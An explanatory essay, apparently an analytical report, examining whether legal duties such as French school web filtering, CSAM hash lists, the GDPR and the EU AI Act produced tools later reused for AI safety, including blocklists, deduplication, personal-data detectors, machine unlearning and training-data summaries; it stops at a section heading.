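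The team chose strict thresholds for the rules on dating sites and harmful terms. In a footnote, they accept that their blocklist includes many harmless websites because they wanted to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. This is the plainest statement of a safety purpose for this step among the corpora discussed here. But the footnote is about thresholds the team added because they found UT1 insufficient, so it is weaker evidence about UT1 itself.

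*FLUX* applied the list to a 2025 sample of Common Crawl and removed 12,057 documents. It reports the share of tokens removed (the words and word fragments that a model reads), whereas RefinedWeb reports the share of pages. The printed share of 0.26 percent does not match the rest of the table. The removed documents contained 16.75 million of the stated 424.9 billion input tokens, which would be about 0.004 percent.

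The percentages printed for the other address filters all imply a total nearer 6.4 billion tokens, so these rows may come from a smaller sample. If they do, and the sample's documents were of average length, the list removed about 0.3 percent of them, roughly half of RefinedWeb's share. If the larger total is correct, the list removed about 0.005 percent of documents, less than a hundredth of RefinedWeb's share. *FLUX* compared four versions of the pipeline, but all four included the list, so the paper can't show whether these removals changed a model's behaviour.

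On this evidence, UT1 is at best a weak case of a spillover. The legal duty applied to schools and concerned what pupils could see, not what developers could put in a corpus. The list grew out of a bandwidth problem rather than the duty, and the duty's effect on its later growth is unknown. The list served a safety purpose in the Japanese corpus. In RefinedWeb, that purpose was mixed with ordinary quality control, since the same step was also meant to remove spam and file-hosting sites.

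Developers would probably have had a filter even without the circular. The university already had its own reasons to keep a list, and other filters were available. Google's SafeSearch did the same job for MassiveWeb, an earlier corpus. According to Prigent's slides, nearly all commercial filtering software in 2005 relied on address lists, which the companies treated as valuable assets. UT1 was unusual mainly because anyone could download and reuse it under an open licence. If demand from schools kept a public university updating and sharing the list for twenty years, French law deserves some credit for a free tool, but that link is inferred.

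### Fingerprints of illegal images

Hash lists of child abuse images owe much more to the law. There are two main ways to make the fingerprints they contain.

A cryptographic hash works like the fingerprints used in exact deduplication. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But anyone can avoid a match by cropping the picture or saving it at another quality.

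A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Two copies of one photograph at different sizes might differ in two or three of the 64 digits, while two unrelated photographs typically differ in about half. The program reports a match if the number of differences is below a chosen limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft created, is a more elaborate perceptual hashing system.

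American law creates demand for these lists without requiring anyone to use them. It bans everyone from knowingly receiving or distributing abuse images. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code also requires online service providers to report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about them, but it explicitly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such images. A company that scans its servers with PhotoDNA therefore does so by choice, but it must report what it finds. The duty covers companies that run communication, storage or computing services for the public, so it may not apply to a group that only compiles a dataset.

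According to IT World Canada, non-profits that receive and process reports of online abuse build the databases behind PhotoDNA. The law thus generates many of the reports used to build the lists, but it gives dataset builders a weaker incentive to search their data. The criminal ban depends on what a person knows, and a builder who never checks a dataset is less likely to know what it contains.

### The LAION-5B dataset

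LAION-5B is an example of how this could go wrong. The dataset, published for machine-learning research by the non-profit LAION, consisted of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. In 2023, according to Fortune (2023), a researcher noticed suspicious keywords in image descriptions in a public dataset and alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory.

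*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined four methods. Cryptographic hashes found exact copies of known images, and PhotoDNA found altered copies. A nearest-neighbour search, which could find images that were not on any list, represents each picture as a series of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar numbers, and retrieves the pictures closest to a known example. The fourth method used classifiers.

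According to a report copied in the AI Incident Database, the researchers never looked at the images because most American institutions may not legally view them, even to check a match. They sent the matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

Press reports gave different totals because some counted suspected images and others confirmed ones. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances, and MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reported at least 1,008 confirmed ones. Even the higher number is only about one link in 1.8 million, but it is a minimum because the researchers checked only part of the dataset, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) points out.

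This rarity makes hash lists especially useful. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000 would produce nearly six million false alarms on LAION-5B, and almost nobody could lawfully sort through them. Matching cryptographic hashes produces practically none, but it finds only images that someone has already reported and an organisation has already listed.

LAION filtered the dataset before releasing it. In response to the study, it said that it had developed and published its own rigorous filters for illegal content, and that it was working with the Internet Watch Foundation to identify and remove such content. LAION's leaders had also acknowledged, in public chats that 404 Media found, that abuse images might have entered their datasets.

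Restricted access to the lists may explain part of the failure. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, the Hugging Face user mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had filtered one of its other datasets for abuse images. A member of LAION answered that the group had filtered out explicit images as far as possible, but that he did not believe it had access to all of NCMEC's hashes. Organisations have good reasons to limit access, since an abuser with the full list could test which images a scanner would miss. But this also prevents a volunteer project from downloading the list, as it can with UT1. Inexperience may also have contributed. Fortune quoted the impression that the builders were enthusiasts who knew little about the available safety measures.

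LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, when it received an advance copy of the study, and released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre and Stanford supplied lists of hashes for links and images. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched, including the 1,008 from Stanford's study, and kept about 5.5 billion. It calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links had probably stopped working. That is reasonable for images on the partners' lists, but the dataset may still contain links to images that nobody has reported.

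The new release did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel's team nevertheless recommended withdrawing models based on an older version of Stable Diffusion where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time of the new release.

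In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to train nudity detectors. More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 projects the Centre reviewed, 13 had used the dataset's images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Some of these researchers were presumably trying to make AI systems safer, and they handled illegal images because nobody had checked the dataset against the existing lists.

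The public record mostly covers open datasets, which outsiders can inspect, and much less is known about the private corpora of large companies. OpenAI's August 2026 account of its GPT-5.6 models mentions filtering sexual content involving minors, but no outside researcher seems to have published an audit of such a corpus comparable to Thiel's study.

### The same images in a new place

The law clearly helped create hash lists. Without a criminal ban and a duty to report, some charities and companies would still have tried to stop these images from spreading, but they would have received far fewer reports. Ordinary commercial motives would not have replaced the law, because removing one image in several million does not make a model better at its other tasks. Hash lists therefore meet most of the conditions for a spillover more convincingly than UT1 does.

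The difficulty is that the purpose barely changed. The abuse images that LAION's dataset linked to were illegal on the websites that hosted them and would have been just as illegal on the computer of a developer who downloaded them. When LAION matched its links against the hash lists, it used the lists for their original purpose of finding illegal images. Tech Newsday's *Scraped images of sexually abused children found in AI training database* summarises the study's advice for future datasets as checking them against known lists, which extends the original duty to a new kind of collection.

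Filtering a corpus serves a purpose that the law already covered, even when it prevents new images from being made. Deleting an image from a social network stops people from seeing it there, but deleting it from a corpus may also stop a model from learning to generate others, including images of children who might never have appeared in the originals. This is a serious safety benefit. American law already treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a real picture of a child being abused, so a filter that makes such images less likely serves the same prohibition.

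The skills involved might be useful in more areas than the lists. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that he came to Stanford with experience in child safety and built technology there for analysing social media platforms before turning to training data. Someone with the same skills could start from a few confirmed examples of dangerous laboratory protocols and search a corpus for their nearest neighbours. But nearest-neighbour search is a standard technique with many other uses, and none of the accounts of the LAION study connects the study to later work on weapons.

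The lists themselves would be hard to adapt to filtering out dangerous knowledge. An abuse photograph harms the child in it, so finding copies of that photograph is valuable even if the tool can't recognise anything else. But instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any wording. A cryptographic hash of one document would miss a version with a single changed comma, and a fuzzy fingerprint that allowed for small edits would still miss a paraphrase or translation. Safety teams that want to remove such knowledge therefore depend on keyword filters and classifiers, which have to recognise a subject in previously unseen text.

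## Privacy law, deduplication, scrubbing and unlearning

Privacy law affects much more of a text corpus than the laws on abuse images do, because names and contact details appear all over the web. Deduplication, personal-data scrubbing and machine unlearning now count as privacy measures. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training. The most important law is the GDPR, which the European Union adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. The GDPR can't have prompted the invention of a tool that existed before then, although the 1995 privacy directive it replaced might have contributed.

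### How deduplication finds copies

Checking every pair in a corpus of a billion documents would take about 500 quadrillion comparisons. MinHash, the usual method for finding near-copies, avoids nearly all of them by giving each document a short signature.

Suppose one gardening page says "dilute one part concentrate in ten parts water" and another says "dilute one part concentrate in twenty parts water". Each sentence contains seven pairs of neighbouring words. The sentences have five pairs in common, and together they contain nine distinct pairs. Their Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap, is the first number divided by the second:

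*J* = 5 / 9 ≈ 0.56

MinHash estimates this index without comparing the full lists. A hash function assigns each word pair an arbitrary but fixed number, and the program records the lowest number for each document. The lowest of the nine numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the nine pairs. If it belongs to one of the five shared pairs, the program records the same number for both documents. Otherwise, it records different numbers. The two recorded numbers therefore match with probability 5/9. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the share of matches approximates the Jaccard index.

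In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used runs of five tokens instead of two words, and 9,000 values per document in 450 groups of 20. Two documents were a potential match if all 20 values agreed in at least one group. For a Jaccard index of *s*, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is about 0.4 percent at 0.56, 30 percent at 0.7 and 99.5 percent at 0.8. The method therefore excludes most loosely similar pairs and catches nearly all close ones. The researchers then compared the wording of each potential match and kept the pairs that were more than 80 percent alike. Two 500-word posts that differed only in "ten" and "twenty" would count as duplicates, although the difference matters greatly to anyone mixing the pesticide.

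A second method, the suffix array, finds passages repeated exactly in otherwise different documents. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The word "banana" has six, which in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other. For example, the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana". For a corpus, the program joins all the documents into one sequence, sorts its suffixes and looks for neighbours that begin with the same 50 tokens.

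### A quality tool that regulators adopted

Both methods are older than the GDPR. Udi Manber and Gene Myers published suffix arrays in 1993. Andrei Broder published MinHash in 1997, and the AltaVista search engine used it to keep duplicate pages out of its results. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that OpenAI later used MinHash on the training data for its 2020 language model, GPT-3. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several other models and corpora whose developers removed near-duplicates in similar ways, and says the benefit is equal or better performance with less computation.

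Lee and colleagues found a lot of repeated text that earlier cleaning had missed. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4. Near-duplicates made up 3 percent of the documents in C4 and nearly 14 percent in RealNews, a collection of news articles. They also found near-copies of 4.6 percent of C4's test documents in its training data, which inflates a model's test scores.

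They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. When the model trained on the original generated text without a prompt, 1.9 percent of its tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. The figure fell to 0.19 percent after deduplication with MinHash and 0.14 percent with suffix arrays. The models trained on deduplicated data were generally about as good at predicting new text, and sometimes better.

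Lee and colleagues left privacy to future work and warned that deduplication alone could not remove bank passwords or medical records. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) studied how deduplication affects privacy. In its tests, models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Of two models that Lee's team had trained, the one trained on deduplicated text emitted about a twentieth as much training data as the other. An attacker must also recognise which outputs are copies, and the methods for doing so performed close to chance on passages that had appeared only once.

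Concern about privacy influenced this work, but that concern came from research on attacks. Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the suffix-array code for Lee's team, had also led the development of the attack that Kandpal and colleagues tested. His involvement is evidence that privacy researchers improved the tool, not that a legal duty prompted it.

Regulators recommended deduplication after researchers were already using it. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a large multilingual dataset, called deduplication "a key tool" and cited research on both performance and memorisation. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, mentioned it among possible safeguards in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In July 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, published its recommendations on whether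 the GDPR applies to a model (CNIL, 2025). The current text, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), advises developers to remove exact and approximate duplicates because models tend to memorise repeated personal data first.

Privacy law thus adopted a tool that developers already used to improve their models, so deduplication fails the second and fourth tests for a spillover. The law could still lead developers to deduplicate more thoroughly than quality alone would justify. Even after deduplication, Lee's models copied more when prompted with text from a repeated passage than from a unique one, which suggests that stricter methods might help. But stricter methods can remove good text. The ROOTS team first used a different fingerprinting method and found that it wrongly matched long documents, so they switched to suffix arrays for those.

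More thorough deduplication would probably do little to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. It makes the model less likely to reproduce a particular page verbatim, but it leaves at least one copy of that page in the corpus.

### Detectors for personal details

Developers usually find personal details with pattern rules, named-entity models or both. A pattern rule describes the shape of a string. A rule for email addresses, for example, matches some characters, an @ sign, and a domain name with a dot in it. Such rules are fast, and people can read them to see what they will catch. But they miss an address written as "jane at example dot org", and they may mistake the software version number 10.2.0.1 for an IP address. They also work poorly for people's names, which have no fixed shape.

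A named-entity model labels each word in a text as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. It uses the surrounding words, so it can label Florence as a person and Lincoln as a city in the sentence "Florence moved to Lincoln last spring". It tends to make more mistakes with names and languages that were rare in its training examples, and with untidy text such as lists and page menus. Even a perfect named-entity model wouldn't distinguish a private person's name from a head of state's, and a developer who deleted every name would lose much of the historical information in the data.

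Both kinds of detector are older than the GDPR. Programmers have matched patterns in text for decades, and researchers in the 1990s were building named-entity systems to extract facts from news reports. But the law may be more responsible for their use on training data than for deduplication. Masking a telephone number saves no computing time and probably does nothing for benchmark scores, so a developer without a legal reason to do it might not bother.

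### What the EDPB's draft guidelines recommend

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) contain the most detailed European advice on scraped data. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the text may still change. The guidelines cover private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, or that reuse data someone else has scraped.

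The draft recommends that developers limit personal data before collection by considering synthetic data, defining precisely what they want to collect, and filtering out unneeded categories. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) gives examples from the full text of what to exclude, such as bank transactions, location data and platforms used mainly by minors. Developers should also avoid sites that clearly object to scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file. After collection, they could use pattern rules, which the EDPB calls syntax-based filters, to catch details such as telephone and social security numbers. They could then replace real details with synthetic ones where feasible, or anonymise the data.

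Most of these measures give developers a reason to act but don't strictly require any particular tool. The EDPB expects companies to justify scraping mainly by their "legitimate interest". The GDPR accepts this justification only if the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest. Safeguards such as filtering can help a company pass this test, and developers have some choice about how to filter.

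The draft would mainly spread existing tools. The Apertus developers, for example, were already using pattern rules and checking robots.txt files in 2025. The GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, political opinions and sexual orientation, may create the greatest need for new tools. According to PPC Land, the draft tells developers to define filters against such data before collection, delete what gets through, test whether anyone can extract it from the model, and filter the model's outputs. Sentences about someone's illness have no fixed syntax, so finding them takes a classifier that recognises their subject. That is much closer to recognising a dangerous laboratory protocol than matching telephone numbers is, so a good detector for special categories would be a more promising candidate for a spillover.

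Developers may choose paperwork over better detectors. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, criticizes the draft for assuming that developers know what they have collected while admitting that they often can't. Compliance would then come closer to keeping "a defensible record of diligence" than to reducing the intrusion. The post raises the question of whether developers will invest in documentation systems or in collecting data less intrusively. If they mostly choose documentation, the diversion view would describe the result better than the supply view.

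No safety team is known to have reused a personal-data detector. A pattern rule for telephone numbers can't be adapted to recognise nerve agents. A named-entity model could be retrained to label chemicals or pathogens, but a safety team would have more reason to start with one of the models biomedical researchers have long had for finding genes and chemicals in scientific papers.

### Deletion rights and the first unlearning papers

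Scrubbing is useful only before training. After that, according to the EDPB's draft, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". Yet Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. The EU's highest court had already recognised a narrower "right to be forgotten" by search engines in 2014.

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, a 2015 conference paper by Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University. They wanted it for privacy, security and usability. On privacy, they noted that Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014 under the court's ruling, and that companies would honour deletion requests "both to keep users happy and to comply with the law". On security, a malware detector would need to forget any false examples that attackers had slipped into its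 training data. Their usability example was a colleague whose phone kept showing him news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* after a friend borrowed his laptop and searched for it.

Their method works for models that depend on the training data only through a few sums. For example, if 1,000 numbers add up to 52,000 and one of them, 70, has to be removed, the new average is 51,930 divided by 999, and nobody needs to look at the other 999 numbers again. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, an update that took less than a second replaced more than a day of retraining. Three of the four systems in their tests detected malware or spam, so unlearning had a security purpose from the beginning.

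Later papers concentrated on deletion rights. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. The paper also cites the GDPR and examines what developers can do when they are no longer allowed to use a model built from a particular person's data.

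Their answer included an exact definition of deletion. Let *D* be a dataset, *A*(*D*) the model that a training method produces from it, and *R* the operation that removes record *i* from that model. Deletion is exact if

*R*(*D*, *A*(*D*), *i*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *i*).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, and the practical problem is to satisfy it with less computation. Ginart and colleagues did this for *k*-means, a simple method that sorts data into groups. Their algorithms processed deletions more than 100 times faster on average than retraining did.

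Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, extended the idea to deep neural networks, for which nobody had an efficient version of the sums method. They gave a legal motive, citing the GDPR and privacy laws in California and Canada, and wanted to "hold ML to standards such as the right to be forgotten". They deliberately set aside poisoned training data because their guarantee was much stricter than that problem required. This line of research had therefore dropped the security purpose that Cao and Yang began with.

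### Split training

Bourtoule's team called their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It limits how much of a system any one record can influence.

Suppose a hospital has a million patient records. It divides them at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. It also divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000 records, adds the slices to the training one at a time, and saves the model before adding each slice. It makes each prediction by a vote of the 20 models. If a patient in the 41st slice of the seventh shard asks for deletion, the hospital goes back to the version of that shard's model saved after the 40th slice and continues training without the patient's record. The other 19 models weren't trained on the record, so they don't change.

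The method saves a modest amount of time. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as by retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about 2 points.

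Deletions also tend to fall in different shards. If 20 patients at the hypothetical hospital withdrew at once, they would affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) still treats this as one of the method's main weaknesses and tries to reduce it by grouping records by influence instead of at random.

Split training remains a reference point for regulators. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025) calls it the best-known approach. This is an expert report for the EDPB and isn't necessarily its official view. The report is more sceptical of approximate unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model to reduce the influence of a record. They need less computation but lack strong guarantees. Two models trained on entirely different data can end up with similar parameters, so inspecting the parameters can't prove that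 a developer deleted anything.

For a large language model, split training would mean building many separate models, each trained on a small part of the corpus, which would presumably make all of them much worse. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* says that AI companies seem to filter personal data out of their models' answers instead, and doubts whether approximate unlearning would meet a legal standard of complete erasure. Privacy World objects that such filters only hide the data. The French regulator, CNIL, is fairly tolerant of the difficulty. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" when someone exercises these rights against a model. Deletion rights have prompted much research, but they may not have put much pressure on developers to use it.

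### From personal records to dangerous knowledge

AI safety researchers applied unlearning to a different problem in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to measure and reduce the malicious use of language models. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses it. Knowing the answers is a rough indication that a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Researchers usually also give the model a general-knowledge test to check that unlearning hasn't made it worse in other areas.

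The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, which later layers use to work out an answer. RMU trains the model on two collections, one hazardous and one harmless. As *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explains, it pushes the numbers for hazardous text in a random direction while preserving those for the harmless text. In outline, the training minimises

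‖*h*(hazardous) − *c·u*‖² + *α*‖*h*(harmless) − *h*₀(harmless)‖²

where *h* stands for the numbers in the changed model, *h*₀ for those in the original, *u* for the random direction and *c* for how far to push. The first term is small when hazardous text produces something close to noise. The second is small when the model processes harmless text as it did before, and *α* sets how much that matters.

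This procedure does not resemble splitting a dataset into shards, and its goal is different too. Under privacy law, the goal is to erase the influence of one record, whereas a safety team wants the model to lack an ability. Suppose that 1,000 web pages explain how to grow a certain pathogen, and the writer of one page asks for its deletion. A developer who retrained the model without that page would fully meet the definition of deletion used by Ginart's team. But the model could still explain how to grow the pathogen, because it was trained on the other 999 pages. Conversely, a model that could no longer answer any question about the pathogen might satisfy a safety team even if some trace of each page remained.

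Privacy and safety also have different standards of success. For privacy, the ideal is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without the record. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) shows that this can conflict with thorough removal. The paper tests models on slightly altered copies of the deleted examples. It divides the probability that the unlearned model still recognises the copies by the probability that a retrained model does, so a ratio above 1 means that some knowledge remains. The paper's method lowers the first probability, but lowering it further makes the unlearned model easier to distinguish from a retrained one. Someone protecting privacy would therefore want to stop at a ratio of 1, while someone removing dangerous knowledge would accept a much lower one.

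A safety team also can't list everything it wants the model to forget. A person who asks for deletion can usually point to their own record, but nobody has a complete list of the texts from which a model might work out how to make a nerve agent, and some of those texts are ordinary chemistry textbooks.

### How long the removal lasts

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly found that unlearning hides dangerous knowledge without reliably removing it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes this to "cover layers", parts of the model that mask harmful knowledge still present elsewhere. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that the model learns to suppress the target knowledge instead of losing it.

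The main evidence that current unlearning methods don't truly remove knowledge is how easily it comes back. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reviews experiments in which a small amount of further training, or even examples placed in the prompt, restored it. Researchers have also seen it return after training on apparently harmless text unrelated to the forgotten subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that studies keep finding current methods fragile. Many of these papers propose a better method, which gives the researchers a reason to stress the faults of earlier ones. But the papers agree on the basic problem, and a little unrelated training should not restore knowledge that was truly removed.

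This fragility matters most for open-weight models, because their users can train them further. A company that adapts one for customer service might accidentally restore dangerous knowledge. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can control further training, although users may still find prompts that get around the suppression.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning damaged harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subject and some on unrelated topics, and that standard benchmarks can miss this damage. A biology student might get worse answers from a model whose general-knowledge score had hardly changed.

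Some researchers have responded by making it harder to train the knowledge back in. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, such methods still leave the suppressed knowledge in the model's parameters. The paper uses mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Its method aims to move hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which a developer can then remove. The main alternative to all these methods is to filter the corpus before training, so that less has to be removed later.

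### What safety researchers kept

The clearest thing safety research inherited from privacy research is how to set up the unlearning problem. Safety researchers typically give an unlearning method a "forget set" of material to remove and a "retain set" that represents everything the model should still be able to do. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, which is about harmful knowledge, credits this setup to Bourtoule's team, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites Cao and Yang for the same basic aim.

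At least one technique, gradient ascent, has also spread beyond privacy research. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict a text better, and gradient ascent does the reverse for the texts the model is meant to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* credits its use in unlearning to a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues on privacy risks in language models. Gradient ascent is now a common starting point for unlearning in general.

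Safety researchers mostly gave up both the exact guarantee and the use of a retrained model as the standard of comparison. They also gave up split training, although the idea behind it has returned in another form. Bourtoule's team confined each record to one replaceable part of a system, and the removable experts do something similar for a whole subject. Ginart's team had listed this kind of modularity among their principles for efficient deletion. But engineers divide systems into replaceable parts for many reasons, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that one idea led to the other.

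The evidence for a spillover is therefore stronger for unlearning than for deduplication or scrubbing. The 2019 papers cite deletion rights as a reason for the work, and safety researchers later used the approach against a danger that privacy law doesn't cover. It's unclear what would have happened without those rights. Cao and Yang already wanted to remove poisoned data from malware detectors in 2015, and the WMDP team would have had reason to look for a way to remove dangerous knowledge even without a right to be forgotten. RMU doesn't seem to depend on any method designed for deletion requests. Privacy law probably gave safety researchers a problem, vocabulary and literature some years sooner than they would otherwise have had them, but nobody has estimated how many years, and the methods that followed still don't reliably remove dangerous knowledge.

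## Copyright and provenance rules as a source of safety tools

Deletion rights usually matter only after a developer has collected someone's data, but European copyright law lets owners object earlier. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive permits text and data mining (automated analysis of digital material) unless the owner has opted out in a form that software can read. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, note that it remains legally uncertain whether this permission covers training an AI model. Owners cannot opt out of a separate permission for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

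### Two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy on copyright opt-outs, under Article 53(1)(c), and to publish a summary of their training content, under Article 53(1)(d). Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes two documents from July 2025 that help providers comply. One is a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to obey robots.txt files and to crawl only works they can lawfully access. The other is a template for the summary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers must use it.

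Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces them, could act only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary for models already on the market when the duties began.

In the template, providers give the size of their training data in broad ranges, describe their sources and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers also explain how they respected opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content. The Commission left out some detail to protect trade secrets. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, call the result "transparency in aggregate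 rather than precision in detail".

Developers are most likely to reveal that they use the same tools for legal and safety purposes when they answer the question about illegal content. But that question requires only a general description, so they can answer it without building or changing a filter.

### What the deadline produced

The largest developers were slow to comply. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that, after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and Mistral released models with only brief notes on their training data, largely as they had before. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

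Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued to count the published summaries. The Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists 39 summaries found and 20 missing as of 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December, the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The Lab could find roughly two thirds of the expected summaries on both dates, although its lists of missing ones are preliminary.

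The dates suggest that enforcement prompted many of these documents. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the European market in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for that model is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed on 30 July, and Google's summary for the Gemma 4 models is dated 31 July. OpenAI says on its help pages that it publishes its summaries to meet its obligations under Article 53(1)(d). Few of the tools in earlier sections have such a clear link to a mandate. But these documents are useful for safety only if they contain something a safety researcher needs.

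### How the Lab grades a summary

The Lab's method consists of 242 questions about a summary, such as whether it gives the provider's contact details. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the question's importance. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine a transparency grade. Scores for accessibility and comprehension determine a usefulness grade, which reflects how easily someone could act on the information.

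The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for that model, which followed the template, 67.59 percent for transparency (a C+) but only 47.52 percent for usefulness (a D+). The summary lost marks for naming no large public dataset except Common Crawl, for not properly listing the domains OpenAI had crawled, and for describing measures against illegal content that OpenAI "may" take without confirming that it had taken them. The section describing those measures still scored 90 percent for transparency. The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a high grade isn't evidence that its filters work.

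The Lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer more, so a low grade does not necessarily mean a provider broke the law. In the January assessments, a second researcher checked the first one's scores instead of scoring separately. They recorded no disagreements, but might have if they had worked independently.

Of the 64 summaries with grades in December, 46 had a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 had a D+ or worse for usefulness. The best grades mostly went to small, open projects, including Apertus and the models from Pleias. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with a D and an F. Blankvoort and colleagues based those grades on a document that Microsoft published with Phi-4 but didn't label as a public summary. Asked in one field whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

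The Lab's researchers found many summaries only by stumbling on obscure pages. In August, they complained that most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. They concluded that most were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. An outside safety researcher who knows of a website full of dangerous protocols therefore usually can't use the summaries to find out which models trained on it.

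### What developers say about illegal content

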